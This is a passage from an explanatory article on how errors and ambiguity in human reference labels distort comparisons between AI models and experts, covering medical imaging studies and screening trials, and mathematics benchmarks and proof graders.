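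An ordinary test can be just as misleading. Suppose the labels for a yes-or-no test are 85% accurate and a model is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of those in the labels. The model matches a label when both are right (80.75% of items) or both are wrong (0.75%), so it scores 81.5%. A second model that gives the same answer as the label on every item, including the mislabeled ones, is only 85% accurate but scores 100%. The test therefore puts the worse model 18.5 points ahead.

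If the errors really are independent, one can undo the distortion:

model accuracy = (score + label accuracy − 1) / (2 × label accuracy − 1)

This formula turns 81.5% back into 95%. For the second model it gives 121%, which is impossible and shows that the errors are not independent. When labels are right more often than wrong, a model with independent errors cannot score above the accuracy of the labels on a yes-or-no test, apart from luck. A higher score therefore suggests that the model and the labels share mistakes, though they may also share mistakes when the score is lower. Using the formula also requires knowing the accuracy of the labels, which a latent-class model can sometimes infer from the pattern of disagreement.

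Xu and colleagues advise collecting a small number of true labels to check their assumptions. The informative items are those whose pooled label is wrong. If pooled labels are 90% accurate, biopsies for 200 patients would reveal about 20 wrong labels. If the model repeated most of those 20 mistakes, its lower bound would be in serious doubt. The patients should be a random sample, not only those whose scans divided the panel, because a unanimous panel can also be wrong.

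In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) criticize claims that models understand language better than people. They don't discuss the bounds, but many of their objections apply to any comparison with raters. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems outscored people on six. On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only part of the test set, and on one of those only 3%. Raters on one task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Beating raters like these shows little about how a model compares with a careful expert.

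Declerck and colleagues also found mistakes in the reference labels. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the dataset's answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes. In another task, raters decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When 25 people at a conference tried six of its items, most disagreed with the official label on three.

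An earlier study that Declerck and colleagues cite comes closest to showing that systems copied mistakes in the labels. It looked only at items on which all five human raters agreed. On these items, the comparison shifted in people's favour by more than three points on average, partly because choosing items on which people agree favours people. But on some tasks the systems also scored lower on these items than on the full test, which included wrong and ambiguous labels. If bad labels had only lowered the systems' scores, those scores should have risen on the unanimous items. Declerck and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the systems had learned quirks of the datasets. They conclude that the evidence shows neither that the models were superhuman nor that people were still better.

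### Mistakes and ambiguous items

The bounds assume every item has one right answer. When an item has several, raters can disagree without being wrong, and a model's accuracy on that item has no clear meaning. It therefore helps to know how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes.

A difficult item can still have one right answer. DTU's *Imperfect and uncertain labels* (2026), a set of summer-school slides, distinguishes the problem of images that contain too little information, such as blurred ones, from that of raters who lack knowledge or don't make enough effort. Better training helps only with the second. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three dermatologists had reviewed photographs from 716 cases, and all three considered the images good enough to grade in only 318, though every patient had a particular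 condition whether or not the photographs could show which.

Having the same person label an item twice measures that person's inconsistency separately from differences between raters. In the retinal data of Guan and colleagues, two grades of the same image by one doctor differed about two-thirds as often as grades by two different doctors. The remaining third of the disagreement between doctors presumably comes from lasting differences between them, such as where each draws the line between mild and moderate disease.

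A doctor may change a grade out of carelessness or because the image is on the border between two grades. Looking at which images had their grades changed helps to tell these causes apart. Careless changes should appear on easy images as well as hard ones, while borderline changes should occur mostly on images that other doctors disagree about.

Nakamura and colleagues looked for this kind of concentration of disagreement across people and models. They gave 13 language models their 14 sets of texts and the codebook, the written instructions they had followed themselves. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, a model matched one coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66% when they disagreed. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided people. The same texts divided the 165 crowd workers in the experiment, who agreed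 with the three coders less than the models did.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement, and that a human label shouldn't automatically be preferred when a model disagrees with it. The second conclusion is better supported. A blurred scan could also divide both people and models, even though it has only one right answer. Disagreement about the same items therefore shows that they are hard, but not necessarily ambiguous.

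Better evidence for ambiguity comes from a study in which they changed the instructions. After they gave clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts, and most of the newer models also agreed with people more. Since the texts were the same, the old instructions must have left room for different answers, although some of the rise may have come from the coders having seen the texts before. Nakamura and colleagues point out, however, that a rule counting every unclear text as "no" would also raise agreement but could make the labels a worse measure of what the researcher cares about.

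Ambiguous or difficult items can also hide real differences in skill. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) model a new expert as someone who votes like the experts who set the labels. If three out of five chose the majority answer, the new expert has a 60% chance of matching it, close to a coin toss. They tested this by comparing the answers of three radiologists and several AI models with labels from five other radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. When the five had split three to two, the three radiologists matched the majority about 63% of the time, compared with 95% when the five were unanimous.

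The gap between radiologists and models depended heavily on which X-rays were in the test. When spotting medical devices, radiologists matched a unanimous panel 98% of the time, compared with 72% for Google's Gemini 3. When the panel split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, but some of their groups are very small. Gemini 3 also did much worse than radiologists at finding enlarged hearts when the panel was unanimous, but only about six of those 162 X-rays were labelled positive.

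Their advice works well for showing that a model is worse than experts, but less well for showing that it is better. The whole panel can make the same mistake on a unanimous item, and a model that is right where most experts are wrong will lose points at every level of agreement. In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues propose a measure with a similar limit. It compares how far a model differs from the raters with how far the raters differ from one another. By this measure, the paper's models beat the best human experts on two medical imaging tasks. But a model that always gives the typical answer will do well even when that answer is wrong.

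Another approach keeps the uncertainty in the labels when scoring the model. Dermatologists often list several possible conditions for one patient, but most evaluations reduce the lists from several doctors to a single diagnosis. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) use the lists to estimate how probable each condition is, and how uncertain that estimate is. They draw many plausible sets of probabilities, score the model against each and average the results. They found that the usual method overestimated a model's performance on skin conditions, and that scores could vary by several percentage points.

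Reducing expert opinions to a single label can also cause a model's uncertainty to be understated. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), Stutz and several of the same colleagues studied models that give a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. They adjusted the sets to include the single label chosen by expert vote 72% of the time. The sets fell short of that target by 10% on average when measured against the experts' full range of opinions.

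Both methods represent what experts think more faithfully than a single vote does, but neither can detect a mistake that all the experts share. If every dermatologist rules out the condition the patient has, its estimated probability will be close to zero, and a model that names it will lose points.

For items that remain ambiguous after the instructions are as clear as possible, Nakamura and colleagues suggest the simpler method of calculating the result twice, once with all of them counted as "no" and once with all of them counted as "yes". If 300 out of 1,000 texts are clearly negative campaigning and another 100 could go either way, the share of negative campaigning is between 30% and 40%. Calling a clear text ambiguous makes the range wider than necessary, but missing an ambiguous one can make it too narrow, so the researchers advise counting a text as ambiguous whenever another reading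 is defensible.

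## Medical imaging: compare readers and models with biopsies and outcomes

In medicine, researchers can often check an expert's reading of a scan against a biopsy or against whether the patient later becomes ill. Studies that do this can show whether a model is more accurate than the people who read the same images. Many studies instead score the model against a person's reading, which measures only whether the model agrees with that person.

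### Rank the reference standards

The table lists common reference standards for a disease such as cancer, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Reference standard | What it corrects | What it can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, same image | Nothing | The reader's slips, and any disease the image doesn't show |
| Panel vote, same image | Random slips | Mistakes that most readers share |
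| Adjudication, same image | Slips and misapplied criteria | Any disease the image doesn't show |
| A better kind of scan, read separately | Disease the first image doesn't show | The limits of the second scan and its reader |
| Biopsy or surgery | Nearly all doubt about the tissue sampled | Patients who had no biopsy, or whose biopsy missed the tumour |
| Follow-up | The lack of evidence on patients who had no biopsy | Disease that began after the scan or hasn't surfaced yet |

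Panels and adjudicators remove careless mistakes, but labels improve much more when adjudicators also have evidence that was not in the image, such as the patient's later scans. So when a paper reports an "adjudicated" reference standard, what the adjudicators saw matters more than how senior they were.

A biopsy gives near certainty about the tissue the needle reached, but doctors biopsy only some patients. Follow-up can cover everyone, but it is hard to be sure that a cancer found 18 months later was already there on the day of the scan. A study can combine the two by using biopsies for suspicious cases and follow-up for the rest.

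Labels at the top of the table can also be less accurate than the same doctors' diagnoses in everyday practice. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 people who worked on medical imaging models at Google Health. One team asked doctors to rate the risk of glaucoma, an eye disease, from a single photograph of the retina. In a clinic, those doctors would also have had the patient's age, family history, eye pressure and earlier visits, and a specialist said that diagnosing from so little would be "clinically unacceptable". At least one photograph received all four possible risk levels from different doctors. A model that is more accurate than labels like these may not be more accurate than the same doctors in their clinics.

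### When the reference is a reading of the same image

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of models that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image the model received. Two more combined a reading of the image with other information, and in one the reviewers could not determine what the reference standard was. Only eight studies used an independent reference. Five of these checked ordinary X-rays against cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, and one used tissue. The other two used the outcome of treatment years later, which tests whether a model can predict recovery, not whether it can detect disease.

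The reviewers don't claim these 44 studies represent the whole field. They screened and coded the papers in a single pass with help from an AI model, but they checked every classification of a reference standard against the paper's wording.

Ordinary dental X-rays miss most of this disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study of 67 teeth from human cadavers, in which a single digital X-ray showed 27% of the lesions that pathologists found in the tissue, while cone-beam CT showed 89%. Suppose 100 teeth are diseased and a dentist marks 27 of them on the X-rays. One model marks the same 27. A second model marks those and 30 more of the diseased teeth, using faint textures that dentists don't use. The second model finds more than twice as many diseased teeth, but in a test against the dentist's labels, the extra 30 count as false alarms and it ranks below the first model.

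Such a study therefore cannot show that a model beats readers. The dentist whose labels serve as the reference would score 100% by definition, and a larger panel doesn't help if all its members miss the same 73 teeth. The bounds of Xu and colleagues don't help either, because they can fail when the model repeats the panel's mistakes, and the model and the panel may both miss a lesion because it barely shows on the X-ray. Hiding the model's answers from the readers prevents them from copying it, but doesn't prevent mistakes that come from using the same image.

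The second model in the example is plausible. The review cites research in which texture measurements distinguished healthy areas from areas where readers saw no lesion on the X-ray but cone-beam CT showed one. Training on the readers' labels teaches a model to ignore this texture information.

Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate what a reported score would mean if the model depended on the disease only through the human label:

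true sensitivity = Sₘ × Sₕ + (1 − Cₘ) × (1 − Sₕ)

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or model detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it correctly clears. Sₘ and Cₘ are the model's sensitivity and specificity against the human labels, and Sₕ is the human reader's sensitivity against an independent reference. With a reported Sₘ of 90%, a Cₘ of 98% and an Sₕ of 27%, the model's true sensitivity is about 26%. The reviewers call this a scenario rather than a correction. The true sensitivity would be higher than 26% if the model found some of the cases the reader missed, and slightly lower if it missed all of them. The same-image study cannot distinguish these possibilities.

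One commercial family of products had very different sensitivities in two studies that used different reference standards. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against two people's readings of the same 20 X-rays. In another study, of 334 X-rays, it was 47.9% against cone-beam CT scans, which two root-canal specialists read without knowing the other results. The studies also differed in their patients and design, so the reference standard may explain only part of the drop. The second study could also compare the product with clinicians, who detected 65.3% of the diseased teeth.

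Dentists' readings are still the right reference if a developer claims only that a model finds the dark areas a dentist would mark.

### Three comparisons with an independent reference

Lee and colleagues tested a model for detecting intussusception, an emergency in which part of a small child's bowel slides into the next part, and used ultrasound to establish the diagnosis. Deng and colleagues tested a model for distinguishing liposarcoma, a cancer of fatty tissue, from benign lumps on ultrasound, and compared its classifications with the diagnoses in the medical records. Alarifi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose chatbot, on mammograms and used biopsies as the reference.

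| Test | Reader or model | Sensitivity | Specificity | All cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intussusception, 158 children | Model | 81.7% | 81.7% | 82% |
| | Three radiologists | 49.7% | 77.1% | 69% |
| | The same radiologists with the model's output | 47.6% | 93.0% | 79% |
| Liposarcoma, 95 patients | Model | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| | Two specialists | 82% | 99% | 95% |
| | Two residents | 70% | 94% | 87% |
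| Mammograms before biopsy, 100 examinations | ChatGPT-5.2 | 95.1% | 10.3% | 62% |
| | Radiologists | 82.0% | 56.4% | 72% |

The clearest example of a model outperforming radiologists is in detecting intussusception. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, trained a model on abdominal X-rays from two hospitals and tested it on children from two others. They took the training labels from ultrasound, which has a sensitivity and specificity above 97% for this condition, so people's ability to read the X-rays didn't limit what the model could learn. The model found 40 of the 49 affected children, while the radiologists found about 24 on average.

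Six months later, the radiologists read the same X-rays again with the model's output. They still missed about half of the cases, but their specificity rose sharply, mostly because a first-year resident who had cleared 55% of the healthy children now cleared 93%. The readers seem to have used the model to dismiss their own suspicions but not to find cases they had missed. They were still slightly less accurate than the model alone.

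The study had only three readers, and two of them were still in training. The third, a paediatric radiologist with more than ten years' experience, cleared more healthy children than the model did (89.0%) but found only 46.9% of the cases. The paper also appears to have swapped two of the model's results. It reports that 90.8% of the children the model flagged had the condition and that 66.7% of those it cleared did not, but the case counts imply that the two percentages should be switched. About a third of the children the model flagged therefore did not have the condition, which matters to a hospital deciding whom to send for ultrasound.

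For liposarcoma, the evidence suggests that a model is about as accurate as specialists. *Artificial intelligence for ultrasound-based differentiation of soft tissue liposarcoma from benign masses* (Deng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that the model classified 92 patients correctly, compared with 90 for each specialist and 83 for each resident. Only its lead over the residents was statistically significant. The model missed one cancer, while the specialists missed five and four, but the test included only 25 cancers, all from the hospital that had supplied the training data.

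The way the model scored patients may also have helped it. Patients with liposarcoma contributed 12 or 13 images each, and those with benign lumps six or seven. The model rated every image and then averaged the three highest ratings for each patient. The top three of 13 random ratings tend to be higher than the top three of six, so patients with liposarcoma would tend to score higher even if the model couldn't tell the two conditions apart. Using the same number of images for every patient would remove this advantage.

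A new model is not always more accurate than the experts, as the mammogram study shows. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues, 2026) compared the chatbot with the radiologists' original reports on 100 examinations, 61 of which turned out to be cancer. The chatbot found 58 of the cancers but also flagged 35 of the 39 healthy cases, so it was right 62% of the time. A program that always answered "cancer" would have been right 61% of the time. The chatbot also named the correct breast for only 37 of the 61 cancers.

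Alarifi and colleagues suggest that such high sensitivity could help sort urgent cases. A model that flags 93 out of 100 examinations probably wouldn't help, because moving those cases forward would barely change the order of the queue. They tested a general chatbot, so the result doesn't apply to systems built for mammography.

### Verification bias

Doctors rarely biopsy a woman whose mammogram looks normal. A study limited to women who had biopsies therefore leaves out most of the cancers that radiologists missed and most of the healthy women they correctly cleared. This distortion, called verification bias, arises when a test's result affects who receives the reference standard.

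Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 100 of them have cancer. Radiologists flag 70 of the cancers and 300 healthy women, and only these 370 women have biopsies. A model flags 80 of the cancers: 60 that the radiologists found and 20 that they missed. The model's sensitivity is 80% and the radiologists' is 70%. But among the women who had biopsies, the radiologists found all 70 cancers and the model found 60, so the radiologists appear more sensitive, at 100% to the model's 86%. If the researchers then assume that everyone without a biopsy is healthy, they will count the model's 20 extra cancers as false alarms.

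Biopsy data also understate the radiologists' specificity. In the example, they cleared 9,600 of the 9,900 healthy women, or 97%. But the only healthy women who had biopsies were the 300 that the radiologists wrongly flagged, so the radiologists' specificity in the biopsy data is zero.

The ChatGPT comparison used mammograms from 100 women who had gone on to biopsy, out of a screened group of 1,225. The selection was less extreme than in the example, because the radiologists had reported 33 of the 100 as negative, so something else must have led to those biopsies. Still, a specificity of 56.4% in this group shows little about how often radiologists raise false alarms in ordinary screening, and Alarifi and colleagues warn against applying their figures to a screening population. The children in the intussusception study were also a selected group, since all were suspected cases who had received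 an ultrasound.

Researchers can compare the radiologists and the model fairly without biopsying everyone. In the example, suppose they biopsy every woman flagged by the radiologists, the model or both. They will find 90 cancers, of which 60 were flagged by both, 10 only by the radiologists and 20 only by the model. They won't find the 10 cancers that both missed, so they can't calculate either sensitivity. But they can tell that the model's sensitivity is higher, because it flagged 80 cancers and the radiologists flagged 70, and the ratio between the sensitivities is 80 to 70 however many cancers both missed.

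According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the ScreenTrustCAD study sent examinations with a high enough AI score to a consensus discussion even when the radiologists had cleared them. A woman flagged only by the model could therefore get a biopsy, but the group could still send her home if it saw nothing on the mammogram.

### Cancers that appear after a normal scan

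Follow-up reveals some of the disease that biopsies miss. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. These cancers are useful for testing a model because the radiologists did not find them.

Not all interval cancers are radiologists' mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases (68.9%). Some of those tumours may not have existed yet, and others may have been present but not visible to radiologists. Radiologists can't distinguish these cases by rereading the mammograms.

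A model can also get credit for detecting an interval cancer by luck, if it flags the right examination but marks the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* compares an AI model's marks with the tumours' locations for 46 such cancers. The model marked the right spot in 16 cases and the wrong one in 11. A test that counted every flagged examination as a success would have credited the model with all 27.

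A model can improve on the cancers radiologists find without improving on the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the same product on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share was almost unchanged (44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version). Testing only on cancers found at screening would not have revealed this lack of improvement.

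### Randomized screening trials

A randomized trial avoids much of the difficulty. If researchers randomly assign women to screening with or without AI support, the two groups should start with about the same number of cancers. They can then compare how many cancers each method finds and how many are diagnosed later, without knowing which women had a hidden tumour.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on its risk score and helped them spot suspicious areas. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of about 80,000 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The position paper *European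 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the next analysis found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading work for radiologists in the AI group.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it did. It did not show that AI support lowers the rate, since the difference could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

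The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, not from reducing interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the interval afterwards, so 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) gives 80.5%. AI support added about 1.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening but removed only about 0.2 interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some may have been harmless, and others may have been dangerous ones that doctors would otherwise have found at the next screening. The European position paper favours the second explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues likewise found that sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, non-invasive kind.

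MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not. It is strong evidence for giving radiologists AI support, but it doesn't show how the software would have done alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram.

The AITIC study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, went further by leaving low-risk examinations to the software. It applied both strategies to the same women rather than randomizing them. According to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But 14.8% more women were called back for further tests, exceeding the study's preset limit.

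When MASAI reported its final results, no other randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening had done so, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. A larger trial has begun in Britain. It is planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years and will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most mammograms, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

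### What better labels buy

Independent evidence is also useful for training. Rodríguez Sánchez, Middelkoop and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over quantity*, trained models to predict from CT scans whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. Researchers usually biopsy one tumour and copy its result to the patient's other tumours. But tumours in the same patient can differ, and an analysis the paper cites found different EGFR results in about 16% of paired samples.

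The researchers trained one model on all 9,222 tumours with copied labels and another on only the 757 that had been biopsied. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen mutated tumour above one without the mutation, so guessing scores 0.5. On patients from the same hospital, the model trained on the larger set scored 0.68 and the other scored 0.62. On patients from elsewhere, both scored 0.62, so better labels had made up for having a twelfth of the data. When the researchers cut the larger training set to the size of the smaller one, the model's average score on outside patients fell to 0.55.

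The large model's lead at its own hospital may have come from the test labels. Most of the 2,251 tumours in that test had copied labels, so a model could score higher by learning the copying errors. When Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues tested only the 181 biopsied tumours, the small model scored 0.67 and the large one scored 0.53, which is close to guessing. Only 18 of those tumours had the mutation, so both scores are very uncertain. The outside test had 482 tumours from 158 patients and presumably used copied labels as well. A model with an AUC of 0.62 is too inaccurate to replace a biopsy.

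*Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* reports similar evidence from dental X-rays. Researchers trained models to find tartar, using either accurate or wrong labels. Wrong training labels made the models worse, but the full effect was visible only when the test labels were accurate. A developer with a limited budget for biopsies should therefore spend some of it on the test set, even if the training set must use cheaper labels.

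Patients can sometimes supply a label that experts can't. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported instead of radiologists' grades of arthritis severity. Black patients in the study reported more pain than other patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of that difference, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grades left out. The grades may still be correct, since they describe visible joint damage rather than pain.

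## Mathematics: check answer keys and proof graders

Anyone with enough training can check a mathematical argument, so a careful reader can settle most disputed labels without waiting years for an outcome. Checking is slow, though, so researchers who test models on mathematics try to save time with three kinds of label. An answer key gives a problem's final answer, such as a number or a formula, and a program compares the model's answer with it. A grade is a person's mark for a written proof. A formal check is the result of running a program that checks every step of a proof written in a special programming language. The key can contain a wrong answer, the grader can miss a gap or reject a sound argument, and the program can accept a proof of the wrong statement.

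### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems written by expert mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research organization. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem before Epoch AI included it. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, the reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

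The true number was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, and people then reviewed them. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version came out on June 12 and addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

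If both reviews counted the same things as errors, the second reviewers had noticed only about one error in eight. They may have used a stricter definition of an error, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. To be sure of an answer, a reviewer has to solve the problem, which can take days, whereas a model can attempt every problem many times. Once a model has pointed to a step, a mathematician can check it fairly quickly. The models could therefore be useful without being more accurate than the reviewers, as long as they pointed to the right places often enough. Epoch left the final decision to people.

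Errors in a key like this one lower the scores of good models. On a yes-or-no test, a wrong model sometimes matches a wrong label by luck. FrontierMath's answers are hard to guess, so that almost never happens, and the score is roughly

score = model accuracy × key accuracy

provided the model is no better or worse on the problems with wrong keys. If 30% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves everything scores 70%.

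Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that relays Epoch's newsletter, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Its most striking example is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose score on the hardest tier rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The post attributes most of this gain to the corrected answers. But the model gained about 13 correct answers, and Epoch had corrected only 12 problems in that tier, so either GPT-5.5 solved practically every corrected problem or something else about the test had changed too.

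If several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a good reason to recheck the key, but not to change it. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) found that different models sometimes take the same unjustified shortcut, which creates a false impression of consensus.

A correct final answer also doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning in models' solutions to problems with known answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about equally well on final answers alone, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's fell by almost 30%.

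### How often graders agree about a proof

IMProofBench contains 77 research-level problems. The mathematician who wrote a problem also grades the models' proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution), without knowing which model wrote each one. To see how reliable these grades are, Schmitt and colleagues had several people independently grade the answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two grades were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%.

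The paper's main text describes this as agreement of about 90%, the more flattering figure. Two people picking grades at random on a four-point scale would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time and match exactly 25% of the time. One point can also separate a complete proof from one with a gap.

Some of the disagreements arose because a model cited a published result that the second grader didn't know, and the grader marked the proof wrong. Schmitt and colleagues expect this to happen less often with the main graders, who know the literature around their own questions. That is plausible, but anyone who grades outside a narrow specialty could make the same mistake, and it always counts against the model that knows more. Graders can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false step, because models also support false steps by citing a "well-known result" that doesn't exist.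 The graders agreed only 74.4% of the time on whether a proof contained invented facts.

They agreed even less, 66.7% of the time, on whether it contained incorrect logic. Schmitt and colleagues attribute this to subjectivity. Graders can reasonably differ on whether to call a mistake logical or conceptual, but whether a step follows from the previous one is a matter of fact, so some of the disagreement must come from graders missing errors or seeing errors that aren't there.

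The Open Proof Corpus uses easier problems and simpler grading. Its thirteen graders had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They marked 5,062 proofs by AI models as correct or incorrect, using written guidelines on which omissions to allow, and official solutions where these existed. They had to justify each verdict, and they could mark it as uncertain or decline a proof they weren't qualified to judge.

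Before the main work began, four experienced graders tested the guidelines on about 300 proofs. About a third of these had two graders, and Dekoninck and colleagues rewrote the guidelines where they had caused disagreements. Over the whole project, about 10% of proofs had two graders, and a coordinator looked into the disagreements. Most arose because one grader had missed an error in the proof, which clearer guidelines could not have prevented.

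The two graders agreed on 90.4% of these proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues assume that graders err independently and infer that each is wrong about 5% of the time. This is close to the best case, because under the upper bound that Xu and colleagues derived from agreement, equally accurate graders can be right no more than 95% of the time here. They could be much less accurate if they miss the same errors.

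Suppose all the disagreements come from proofs with a subtle flaw that each grader catches 30% of the time. Two graders will then disagree on 42% of these proofs, so 23% of all proofs must have such a flaw to produce the disagreement in the corpus. Each grader misses 70% of the flaws, so the error rate is 16% instead of 5%. The coordinator found that most disagreements came from overlooked errors, so there were presumably others that both graders overlooked.

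Partway through the project, the graders also began to see a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They reported that the lists made them faster and more accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the graders' verdicts moved towards o4-mini's after this change and found no significant shift. This suggests that the lists didn't bias graders towards the model's verdicts, but two graders who read the same list may still miss the same unlisted error.

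### Automatic graders

Dekoninck and colleagues then asked models to grade 292 of the proofs. The majority vote of five GPT-5 attempts matched the human verdict 90.8% of the time, and they conclude that GPT-5 judges proofs about as well as people do. The comparison is reasonable because the human figure of 90.4% also measures agreement with another person's verdict. But both figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and both would be higher if the graders missed the same errors.

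Models overlooked flaws in their own work. o3 was right 76.9% of the time when it graded its own proofs, compared with 85% to 88% when it graded proofs by three other models. Three of the four models did worst on their own proofs. A developer should therefore not let a model grade its own proofs, and should be wary of using a closely related model as the grader.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, reached a less favourable verdict on automatic graders. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should cost a certain number of points out of seven. This produced 48 flawed solutions. The method is attractive because the researchers know where the error is, which is the nearest thing that proof grading has to a biopsy. (The final marks still came from people, and an inserted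 error may not resemble the ones that models make.)

Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large gaps between two marks much more than small ones. The human experts scored 0.76 with one another and gave the same mark 58% of the time. No model reached 0.70, even with the official solution and marking scheme, and without them the best model scored 0.53. When each model graded a proof once, the prompt from ProofAutoGrader, an earlier automatic grader, did worse than two other prompts on all four models in that comparison.

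The two papers' results are compatible. The papers used different models, and deciding whether a proof passes is easier than deciding whether it deserves three points or five. The later study also had only 48 solutions to six problems, which is too few to measure small gaps between people and models.

Its most useful result is that having the same model grade a solution repeatedly removes random errors but not leniency. The model Kimi K2.5 gave on average 2.24 points too many when it graded each solution once, and 2.15 too many with a majority vote over 16 attempts. Requiring the model to argue for every possible mark before choosing one reduced the excess to 0.20, but this works only when there is an official solution to compare with.

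It is unclear how much a reference solution helps a grader. In *Do we need frontier models to verify mathematical proofs?* (Naik et al., April 2026, cited in Grayzel, 2026), cheap models were about 10% less accurate than the best ones when they graded without a reference solution. The gap disappeared when Grayzel supplied reference solutions in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026). On a sample of 200 olympiad proofs, the cheap model GPT-OSS-120B matched the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about a hundred times as much, matched it 85.5% of the time. A grader that failed every proof would have matched it 71.5% of the time.

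Grayzel suggests that the reference solution supplied reasoning that a cheap model can't produce for itself. The Open Proof Corpus offers weaker evidence that reference solutions help. Adding the official solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 0.3 points and raised that of the weakest model tested by 4.7, and Dekoninck and colleagues consider the gains too small to be significant. For someone who can't afford the best models, a reference solution is worth supplying when one exists, but it may not make a weak grader strong. New research usually has no such solution.

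### When a stronger model settles the dispute

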